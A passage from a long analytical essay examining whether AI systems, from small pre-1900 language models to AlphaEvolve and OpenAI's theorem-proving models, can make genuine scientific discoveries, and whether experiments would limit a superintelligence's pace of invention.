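Modern models can also influence a vintage model during later training. To make talkie better at following instructions, Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, grade its answers. They also trained it on conversations with a second modern model. They accept that this affects its behaviour, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists after this training. Such influence would matter more in a test of discovery, because a judge trained on the right theory might give higher marks to answers that resemble it.

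### Hla's model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried to get a vintage model to discover quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters, and he trained its standard version on about 22 billion tokens. He acknowledges in the model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard version's training text includes some material from after 1900, so he also built a stricter version, which he trained further on physics texts from before 1900.

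According to Zhang, Hla gave the model descriptions of physical phenomena, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This sounds like Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy, now called photons. Most other attempts failed, and the model usually imitated the wording of old physics texts without showing that it understood how the phenomena were related.

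Even the good answer is weak evidence of discovery, because the model could have adapted either of two earlier ideas. Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and in the late 1890s some physicists suggested that X-rays were short pulses in the ether. Einstein went further by connecting the energy of each packet to the light's frequency. On his account, an electron leaves the metal with at most the energy hf − W, where f is the frequency, h is a constant and W is the energy needed to escape. Brighter light therefore releases more electrons but not faster ones. Deriving this relation would be a much greater achievement for a model than mentioning pulses.

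The prompt can also contain part of the discovery. Heinrich Hertz noticed the photoelectric effect in 1887, but Philipp Lenard did not report until 1902 that the electrons' energy doesn't depend on the brightness of the light. A prompt that includes Lenard's result gives the model a finding that nobody knew before 1900. Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment that had led Einstein towards general relativity. A model that then concludes that gravity resembles acceleration has explained a clue it didn't have to think of.

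In another respect the test was harder than Einstein's own task. Max Planck introduced packets of energy in December 1900, and Einstein could build on his work. A model trained on nothing written after 1899 would have had to come up with Planck's idea as well.

### Why a small model's failure says little

Vintage models are weak even at tasks much easier than discovering quantum theory. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports how several of them did on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. On the harder set, where guessing would get about 25 percent right, Hla's model scored 23.9 percent and talkie 35.6 percent. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6 percent. Some of the questions may assume modern knowledge, which would disadvantage the older models. But a person who could only guess at school science would also fail to discover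 quantum theory, and that failure would not show that the theory was out of reach in 1900.

Other small models show the same weakness. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on texts from 1800 to 1875. It described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", although Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine had appeared in 1843. Her notes may not have been in the training text, but the answer again suggests that a vintage model is a poor guide to what a well-read person of its period could have thought of.

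Some of this weakness comes from the many mistakes made by software that turns scanned pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on this software's output reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple corrections raised this to 70 percent. They also trained a model with the same design as talkie on text from the web. It did better than talkie on average, even after they removed questions that someone in 1930 could not have understood.

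They hoped to release a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3 (2020), in the summer of 2026. In September Yakura and colleagues still counted the original talkie among the largest vintage models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to the first ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Much less text is available for earlier cutoffs. Luo and colleagues collected only 54 billion tokens for their 1913 model and had to train on the same text more than twice. Unless researchers find ways to train better models on less text, the cleanest tests will use weak models, because the strongest models' training data already includes the answers.

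### How Einstein reached general relativity

Some sceptics doubt that size is the real problem. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who imagines asking an AI trained on everything known in ancient Greece how to land on the moon. He expects it to answer that the moon is a god. But the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras had argued that the moon was made of earth, which weakens the example. Old texts contain minority opinions as well as the accepted view, and a capable reader could take the minority opinions seriously.

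Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more careful argument based on the history of general relativity. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity covered only observers who move at constant speed in a straight line. In 1907, while writing a review of the theory, he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel any gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor moves up to meet them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate, just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

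Physicists already knew that all bodies fall at the same rate but could not explain why. In Newton's theory, a falling body's acceleration is g × (gravitational mass / inertial mass). Gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on the body, and inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate. The ratio could differ between lead and wood in Newton's theory, but experiments had shown that it was the same to about one part in a billion. In the accelerating box, lead and wood must appear to fall at the same rate, because only the floor is accelerating.

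The idea also implies that gravity bends light. The box speeds up while a beam of light crosses it, so the beam's path looks slightly curved to the physicist inside. In a box 3 metres wide that accelerates at the same rate as a falling object on Earth, the beam would drop by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is less than the width of a proton, so no measurement in an ordinary room could have suggested that gravity bends light.

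It took Einstein until 1915 to turn the idea into a full theory. In 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help with the geometry of curved spaces. By 1913 they had found a quantity very close to the one in the final theory, but they mistakenly concluded that it didn't give Newton's law when gravity is weak. They published a much more complicated set of equations instead. In 1915, knowing that David Hilbert was working on the same problem, Einstein went back to his earlier approach and submitted four papers in four weeks. The last, on 25 November, gave the equations Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ. The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side the matter and energy that produce it.

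### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses three kinds of reasoning distinguished by the American philosopher Charles Peirce. Someone who knows that rain wets the street and sees rain can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who sees a wet street after many showers can infer by induction that rain wets the street. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained is using abduction, which means proposing a cause for an observation. That conclusion could be wrong, since someone may have washed the street.

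Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory left almost no error to learn from. The one known discrepancy was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, since they had found Neptune in 1846 by the same reasoning. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would probably have added a planet too.

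Zhang also cites a study in which a model learned to predict orbits but not the law behind them. Researchers gave the model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each one.

Zahavy argues that deduction doesn't explain the discovery either, because deduction needs premises and Einstein's were new. He accepts that a modern model given those premises could plausibly derive the rest, and might find mistakes like the one that delayed Einstein and Grossmann for two years. If so, a more reliable mathematician could have saved much of that time without any new experiment, which counts against the claim about limits.

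Zahavy thinks language models lack a particular kind of abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that he accepts that they can do the ordinary kind, as when a doctor matches symptoms to a known disease. Einstein, however, had to invent an explanation that nobody had yet put into words. Zahavy thinks Einstein did this by imagining physical sensations and relating them to the feeling of gravity. He therefore proposes training AI systems in simulated worlds where they can take actions, such as cutting an elevator's cable, and see what happens.

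Hassabis's test would not isolate this ability. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he published a prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. A model trained on everything known by 1911 would already have the idea that Zahavy considers the hardest to reach. It would still need other principles that Einstein settled on in 1912 and 1913, such as the rule that falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths through curved space and time. But much of the remaining work was mathematics, which Zahavy thinks models could do. A fair test of the first step would need training text that stops before the 1907 review. Because Einstein wrote these papers in German, the text would also have to include far more than English.

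### Replies to Zahavy

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) summarises several replies to Zahavy's paper. Farmer disputes that abduction needs a body or physical sensations. Gangloff argues that Zahavy's "jump" is several abilities and that researchers should test each separately. Murphy tries to work around the problem with a program that weighs hypotheses against the evidence and asks a language model for new ones when it needs them.

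Farmer's objection seems the strongest. Einstein's account is evidence of how he reached the idea, but it doesn't show that this was the only way. Every physics textbook covered the equal rate of fall and how objects behave in accelerating vehicles, so someone could have compared the two on paper without imagining how either felt. Zahavy also admits that Newton's theory conflicted with the physics of electromagnetism, and that an AI system could plausibly find this contradiction by reading. The written record therefore contained some sign of trouble, even though the measurements contained very little.

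A harder problem is how a model would decide that this conflict deserved eight years of work. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think the critical missing skill is the ability to ask the right questions and invent guiding principles. The writer Ian Leslie, who is sympathetic to Zahavy, suggests that great scientists rely on deep convictions to decide where to look. Einstein believed that nature was a unified whole, and Michael Faraday's religious belief in an orderly creation encouraged him to look for unity among separate forces. But such convictions also mislead people, and histories of successful scientists leave out most of those whose convictions led to no discovery.

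General relativity supports only the weaker form of the claim about imagining. Einstein started from a familiar regularity, that all objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and used geometry that mathematicians had already developed. He still predicted effects that nobody had observed.

### Discovery in invented worlds

Researchers can also keep models from knowing the answer by inventing a world and hiding its laws. They can then test the strongest modern models, because no book describes the invented world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) reports one such test in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026). Its researchers built a system called Albert, in which several copies of a language model divide up the work. One makes first observations, another proposes theories, and a third runs simulated experiments.

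The researchers put Albert in five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, with laws unlike Earth's. Performance rose sharply with the models released over the previous six months, but it varied widely between models and worlds. In a separate task, Albert had to find the best alloy from 40 base compounds, with a penalty for each experiment, and decide when to stop. There are 658,008 ways to choose five of the 40 compounds, even before considering how much of each to use, so Albert could not try everything. Some versions had extra tools, such as a long-term memory for strategies, but these brought almost no automatic benefit.

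This approach largely prevents leaked answers and, unlike the tests on vintage models, allows experiments. But people wrote the hidden laws, probably using concepts well covered in modern models' training. Someone who has studied physics may find an altered law of gravity much more easily than Newton found the real one. The simulated instruments also work immediately and as designed, whereas Walter Brattain's germanium lost its oxide layer without his noticing.

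## Designs and discoveries made by machines

Real materials can behave in ways that neither a human nor a machine designer predicted, and an automatic search can sometimes use that behavior. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer evolve a circuit on a working chip instead of in a simulation, so the search could exploit the silicon's actual behavior.

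### History: Thompson's evolved circuit

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections software can rewrite. He worked with a corner of 10 by 10 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its neighbours. A string of 1,800 binary digits set the cells' operations and connections. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally include a clock or a few outside parts to measure time, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells reacted in a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to distinguish intervals roughly 100,000 times longer than its cells' reaction time.

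The search began with 50 random strings, as Thompson (1997) describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The computer loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation, then made the other 49 by mixing the better strings and flipping two or three digits in each. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took about two weeks.

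None of the first 50 circuits responded usefully to the tones. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100.

Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered in the final circuit. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

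When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the circuit that had scored best lost about 7 percent of its score. Another circuit came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance. A popular retelling by Damn Interesting (2007) gives the number of cells as 37 and adds that the circuit was unreliable on other chips. Thompson's paper reports no test on another chip, though he worried that the circuit would fail on one.

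Human engineers rarely design like this, because they would have to calculate how every piece of metal and silicon affects every other. They divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, which makes the design easier to understand but leaves much of the chip's behaviour unused. Thompson's search found a kind of circuit that people avoid, and the circuit used an effect that he could only guess at afterwards. The claim about imagining need not apply to a blind search, because the search doesn't have to conceive of a device before testing it.

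The result is consistent with the claim about building, because Thompson supplied a manufactured chip. He also had to give credit for small improvements. His earlier searches, which checked only whether the output was above or below the level for a logical 1, failed.

### History: Koza's genetic programming

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to get a computer to reproduce patented circuits. He used genetic programming, the method that failed to produce even a full adder in Harsh's smaller experiment. Koza's programs were instructions for growing a circuit, usually from a single wire, by inserting components and adding connections.

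In *Automatic design of analog electrical circuits using genetic programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues say that for each problem they mainly had to specify the number of inputs and outputs, the types of component available, and a numerical score that expressed the desired behaviour. A modified version of SPICE3, a standard circuit simulator, predicted what each candidate circuit would do.

In *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues count 21 patented inventions that genetic programming had matched, including six circuits patented after 2000. All 11 runs on those six circuits succeeded. The method also produced two new controllers, and the researchers applied for a patent on them. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) lists the older inventions, including an electrical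 filter that George Campbell patented in 1917. He notes that most of the matching designs did the same job in a different way and so would not have infringed the patents.

Koza's programs had a good description of the components, though no circuit diagrams to copy. A simulator's model of a transistor sums up decades of measurement, so the search could use transistors without anyone rediscovering holes or surface states. The researchers also knew from the patents that each problem had a solution.

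They also had to choose the score carefully. If it gives equal weight to amplification, distortion and bias (an unwanted steady voltage), a plain wire scores very well as an amplifier, because it adds no distortion or bias. Almost any single change to the wire worsens the score, so the search gets stuck.

Between 1987 and 2002, Koza's group moved to computers 13,900 times as fast, and its results went from toy problems to circuits patented in the twenty-first century. The run behind one of the new controllers took almost 29 days on the fastest machine. The group also improved its methods, but faster searching seems to have accounted for much of the progress, which is some evidence against the claim about limits.

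### Radio circuits from Princeton

In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu and colleagues in Kaushik Sengupta's engineering group at Princeton published a related method for designing radio chips in *Nature Communications*. At tens of billions of cycles per second, the shape of a piece of metal strongly affects how a signal passes through it. Engineers usually start from shapes they understand, such as straight lines and loops. The Princeton method instead divides the surface into tiny squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 by 16 grid allows about 10⁷⁷ layouts.

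The researchers trained a neural network on simulated layouts to predict how a new layout would behave, much faster than a full simulation. A search program then used these predictions to look for layouts that met a specification. The designs included amplifiers that work over a wide range of frequencies, and the metal shapes look almost random. Sengupta said that people could not really understand them, but that human designers still had to correct some of the program's mistakes.

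The shapes were new, but the physics came from equations James Clerk Maxwell published in the nineteenth century. Unlike Thompson's search, this one could exploit only effects included in the simulations, so the designs are less likely to depend on the quirks of one chip. Engineers can also check the designs with a full simulation before paying to make them.

### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

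Thompson and Koza relied on random changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, gets its changes from language models trained on a great deal of existing code and mathematics. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores each attempt. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, has a language model modify some of the better ones, and then runs and scores the new programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system saves only correct, high-scoring programs, but tries to keep them varied so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

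AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method both for the blocks and for the numbers within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

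Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because the method can be used again on blocks within them. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns can be split into a four-by-four grid of blocks, and each block can be split the same way, for five rounds in all. The new method then needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90 percent, as many multiplications as Strassen's. This count leaves out additions and the time spent moving numbers in memory, so the method may not be faster in practice.

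It is also new only under certain rules. By 1968 Shmuel Winograd had a method that takes 48 multiplications when the entries are ordinary numbers. It uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be reused for several entries. For 4×4 matrices this takes 8 + 8 + 32 = 48 multiplications. But the identity assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is generally false when a and b are blocks. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't need that assumption, so it can be applied to blocks repeatedly. Other mathematicians soon found a 48-multiplication method that needs neither this assumption nor complex numbers.

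DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a good deal of prior knowledge. Mathematicians already knew that finding such a method is equivalent to breaking up a particular three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, one for each multiplication. The starting program used a standard optimisation technique to look for the pieces. AlphaEvolve improved that program, which then found the 48 pieces. The answer is much easier to check than to find, because anyone can expand the 48 products and see whether they give the right entries.

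Other problems need more help from people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results. DeepMind reported that on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time.

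### Open problems in mathematics

By 2026 AI systems were also proving general statements, which nobody can check by running a program and reading a score. Companies had announced solutions to several well-known problems, but they usually didn't say how many problems they had tried or how much human mathematicians had helped.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark they made with the research group Epoch AI. Bloom, who runs a website that collects the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours, a budget of $300, and no human guidance. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

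Besides what they had learned in training, the models had Lean's library of proved results, algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

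One of the three extra solutions settles a problem that Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8, no two different selections add up to the same total. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also has this property, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in such a set of n numbers. Doubling each time makes the largest number 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that lower it to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are large sets that go below it. The proof builds these sets from specially constructed matrices, which Bloom found more natural to think of as lattices, or regular grids of points.

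Problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, was much easier for Astra. It solved the problem in all six attempts, once for only $47, and Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions contain three different arguments. They describe the argument in their summary as elementary. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians had at least 30 years to find it.

That is fairly strong evidence against the claim about limits in mathematics, because the delay doesn't seem to have been due to missing knowledge. It is weaker evidence of radically new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. Experts will need time to judge how much of these proofs is new. The test also measures only the ability to answer questions, and the two researchers note that finding the right question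 is often the harder part of research.

Problems listed as unsolved have also sometimes been solved already, without many people noticing. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 open Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in earlier papers that Bloom didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Progress on the benchmark has been quick. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released earlier that month.

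### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that they came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's subscription service. A spokesperson said that nearly all the results came from a single instruction to a single AI agent, according to the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai. But OpenAI did not publish the instructions (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*), so outsiders can't tell how much mathematical guidance they contained.

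The manuscripts draw heavily on earlier human work. According to a count cited by Toyo Keizai, the author they reference most is Osamu Fujino, a mathematician at Kyoto University, with 120 citations in 37 manuscripts. Two other manuscripts claim to settle the Haldane conjecture, a physics problem that Hal Tasaki of Gakushuin University had worked on for nearly 40 years. A model without access to Fujino's and Tasaki's papers might have had to discover much of this material itself.

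Experts soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions.

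In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the same figure. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs without Lean versions might contain serious errors. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve.

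Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

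In late October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe fundamental forces. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for about a month while checking it. After its release, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, disputed OpenAI's claims about the proof's importance and said it had few of the new ideas the subject needs. The post is one critic's first reading and does not show that the proof is wrong.

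Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the mathematicians were right, the model would have started with unpublished human work as well as the published literature.

### The enzyme dispute

A dispute about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also concerns unpublished work. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. But a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

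Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped. But if Claude had the group's findings, its contribution was whatever it added to them. Outsiders would need to see what the group told Claude and what Claude suggested in reply to judge that contribution. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this difficulty by choosing problems with no known solution and publishing a list of the tools and papers they supplied.

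Checking what an enzyme does is also harder than checking a proof. Biologists can use software to guess a protein's function by comparing its sequence with those of known proteins, but to confirm the guess they usually have to make the protein, mix it with the substance it is supposed to act on and measure what the reaction produces. A negative result is often ambiguous, because the protein may have folded wrongly or may need another molecule to work.

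### Checking by computer and in the laboratory

Machines have done best at design when they can test an idea quickly and trust the result. AlphaEvolve can run and score a program automatically, and Lean can reject a wrong proof however convincing it looks. Circuit simulators are less reliable because manufactured parts vary. Koza and colleagues note that a commercial circuit might have to work anywhere between −40°C and 105°C, with a weak battery and with parts that differ from their specifications. Each of these conditions needs a separate simulation, and the accuracy of the simulations depends on the models of the parts.

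Some laboratory tests are fast, though. Thompson's experiment ran about 250,000 physical tests in two weeks because he could reconfigure his chip almost instantly. He suggested testing each design on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that it would work on more chips and in more conditions without taking longer to evolve. Chemists and biologists can also run many experiments in parallel, but they cannot reconfigure an enzyme or a crystal in a fraction of a second.

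Another advantage of mathematics is that a machine can make its own missing components. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. The extra work required only computing and existing mathematics. By contrast, when the Bell researchers lacked good germanium crystals, someone had to build the equipment and grow them.

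## Whether the history of invention limits a superintelligence

People who doubt that a superintelligence could invent quickly often have cases like Bell's germanium crystals in mind. In steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Human inventors depended on components and knowledge that earlier people had accumulated.
2. A superintelligence would start from the same stock of components and knowledge.
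3. Adding to that stock takes experiments and construction.
4. Therefore a superintelligence could not quickly invent far beyond human designers.

The conclusion is about speed, but none of the three premises involves time. Someone could accept all three and still expect a century's worth of inventions in a year, provided the experiments and construction went fast enough. The argument also has to show that better thinking can't greatly reduce the number of experiments or the time they take, and most of the disagreement is about that.

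### What a superintelligence would start with

The history of electronics supports the premise about human inventors, at least when it comes to building. A superintelligence would start with the same materials, laboratories and factories as everyone else. But it could start with more knowledge, because no human inventor has ever known everything already discovered. George Boole's algebra and the telegraph relay coexisted for some 80 years before Claude Shannon connected them in his thesis, and a machine that had read about both might have done so much sooner.

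The blog post *Think Twice* (2013) collects older examples. It suggests that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Around 100 BC someone built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, and according to the post nobody built anything as complex for the next 1,400 years. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet the microscope and telescope are recent.

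The gears are the best evidence because someone built the mechanism, although the skills may have died with its makers. The lenses are less convincing, since a telescope needs clear glass and accurately curved surfaces. The post also gives a gap of 2,550 years between an Indian text on inoculation and the first vaccine in 1796, but it seems to date an eighth-century text to the eighth century BC. Edward Jenner also needed an observation about cowpox that knowledge of inoculation alone would not have given him.

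There are far more possible combinations of ideas than anyone has tried. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI might advance. A summary in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) mentions an economic model in which new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time. With 1,000 ideas there are about 166 million groups of three, and with 2,000 there are about 1.3 billion. A machine that judged one group per second would need more than five years for the 166 million, but 1,000 copies would need about two days. Yudkowsky thought the model had little evidence behind it, and most of the groups would be useless. The machine could save time this way only on combinations it could judge without building them.

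A superintelligence might start without some of the knowledge a human engineer has, because some knowledge exists only as practical skill. The team that rebuilt the point-contact transistor for its 75th anniversary had to relearn a forgotten wartime technique, and a machine that had read every surviving paper on transistors might have had to do the same.

### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, defended the premise about experiments in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and said that "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a scenario in which the machine takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, then emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology.

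Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work, and used the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because biologists don't yet have enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also claimed that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

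Part of the scenario he criticised has since come true, as calculation has replaced many experiments. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold program could predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, often in minutes or hours, where laboratory work could take months. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over five decades, and knowing a protein's shape is much less than knowing how to build a machine out of proteins.

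Kelly's collider example is also too strong. In 1964, Peter Higgs and other physicists predicted a new particle by calculation, 48 years before experimenters found it at a collider. But they could not have known whether the prediction was right without the collider.

Kelly had already warned in the 2008 post that scientists would have to test any simulation of a cell against real cells, and that these tests could go no faster than the cells themselves. He developed the point in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and that a complete simulation of a human body would run slower than the body. This is a serious problem for biology, because nobody knows which details of a cell are safe to ignore, but it matters much less for astronomy. A planet's orbit depends almost entirely on a few masses,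 positions and velocities, so a computer can simulate a century of it in a fraction of a second. How much time a simulation saves depends on how well scientists understand what they can leave out.

Even Kelly expected a superhuman AI to speed up discovery significantly, partly because it would ask questions no human would ask. He denied only that it would produce "instant discoveries" on its first day or even in its first year. His examples are good evidence of some delay, but they don't show how long it would last.

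### Thinking in place of experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that such thinkers could also find ways to shorten the wait. A machine might find that old observations already contain the answer, or devise a faster test that is just as reliable. It might run many tests at once and untangle the confusing results afterwards. Instead of asking a laboratory to make many drugs separately, it might ask for one bacterium with the genes to make them all.

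Old observations sometimes contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. Galileo drew Neptune in his notebooks in the winter of 1612–13 and took it for a star, more than 230 years before astronomers identified it as a planet.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule because researchers kept improving their methods. That saving was modest, but the cost of reading a human genome then fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 about twenty years later. Experiments can therefore become much cheaper, though in this case it took human engineers two decades.

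Their most important example is Albert Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data. They say it took eight years for anyone to test the theory on new data, by photographing stars near the eclipsed Sun in 1919. In their view the delay did not slow science, because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could see that it was right.

The eight years must be counted from Einstein's 1911 prediction, since he didn't finish the theory until November 1915. That prediction gave only half the deflection of starlight that the final theory gives. Anyone who had accepted it without a test would have been wrong, but Einstein corrected it by further thinking, before anyone had measured the effect. His case shows both the risk of skipping a test and how much theory can achieve without one.

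Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a more capable civilisation could have tested the theory sooner. One that already had spaceflight, for example, could have compared clocks on satellites in less than a day. But nobody in 1915 had satellites or atomic clocks, which are the sort of missing components the incremental view is about.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson had already objected to building theories on such people. He said that anyone with a theory of how Isaac Newton or Einstein made their leaps should first see whether it explains more common insights, because so little is known about a few extreme cases. Historians also pay less attention to elegant theories that failed. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether, and other physicists worked on the idea for years before giving it up.

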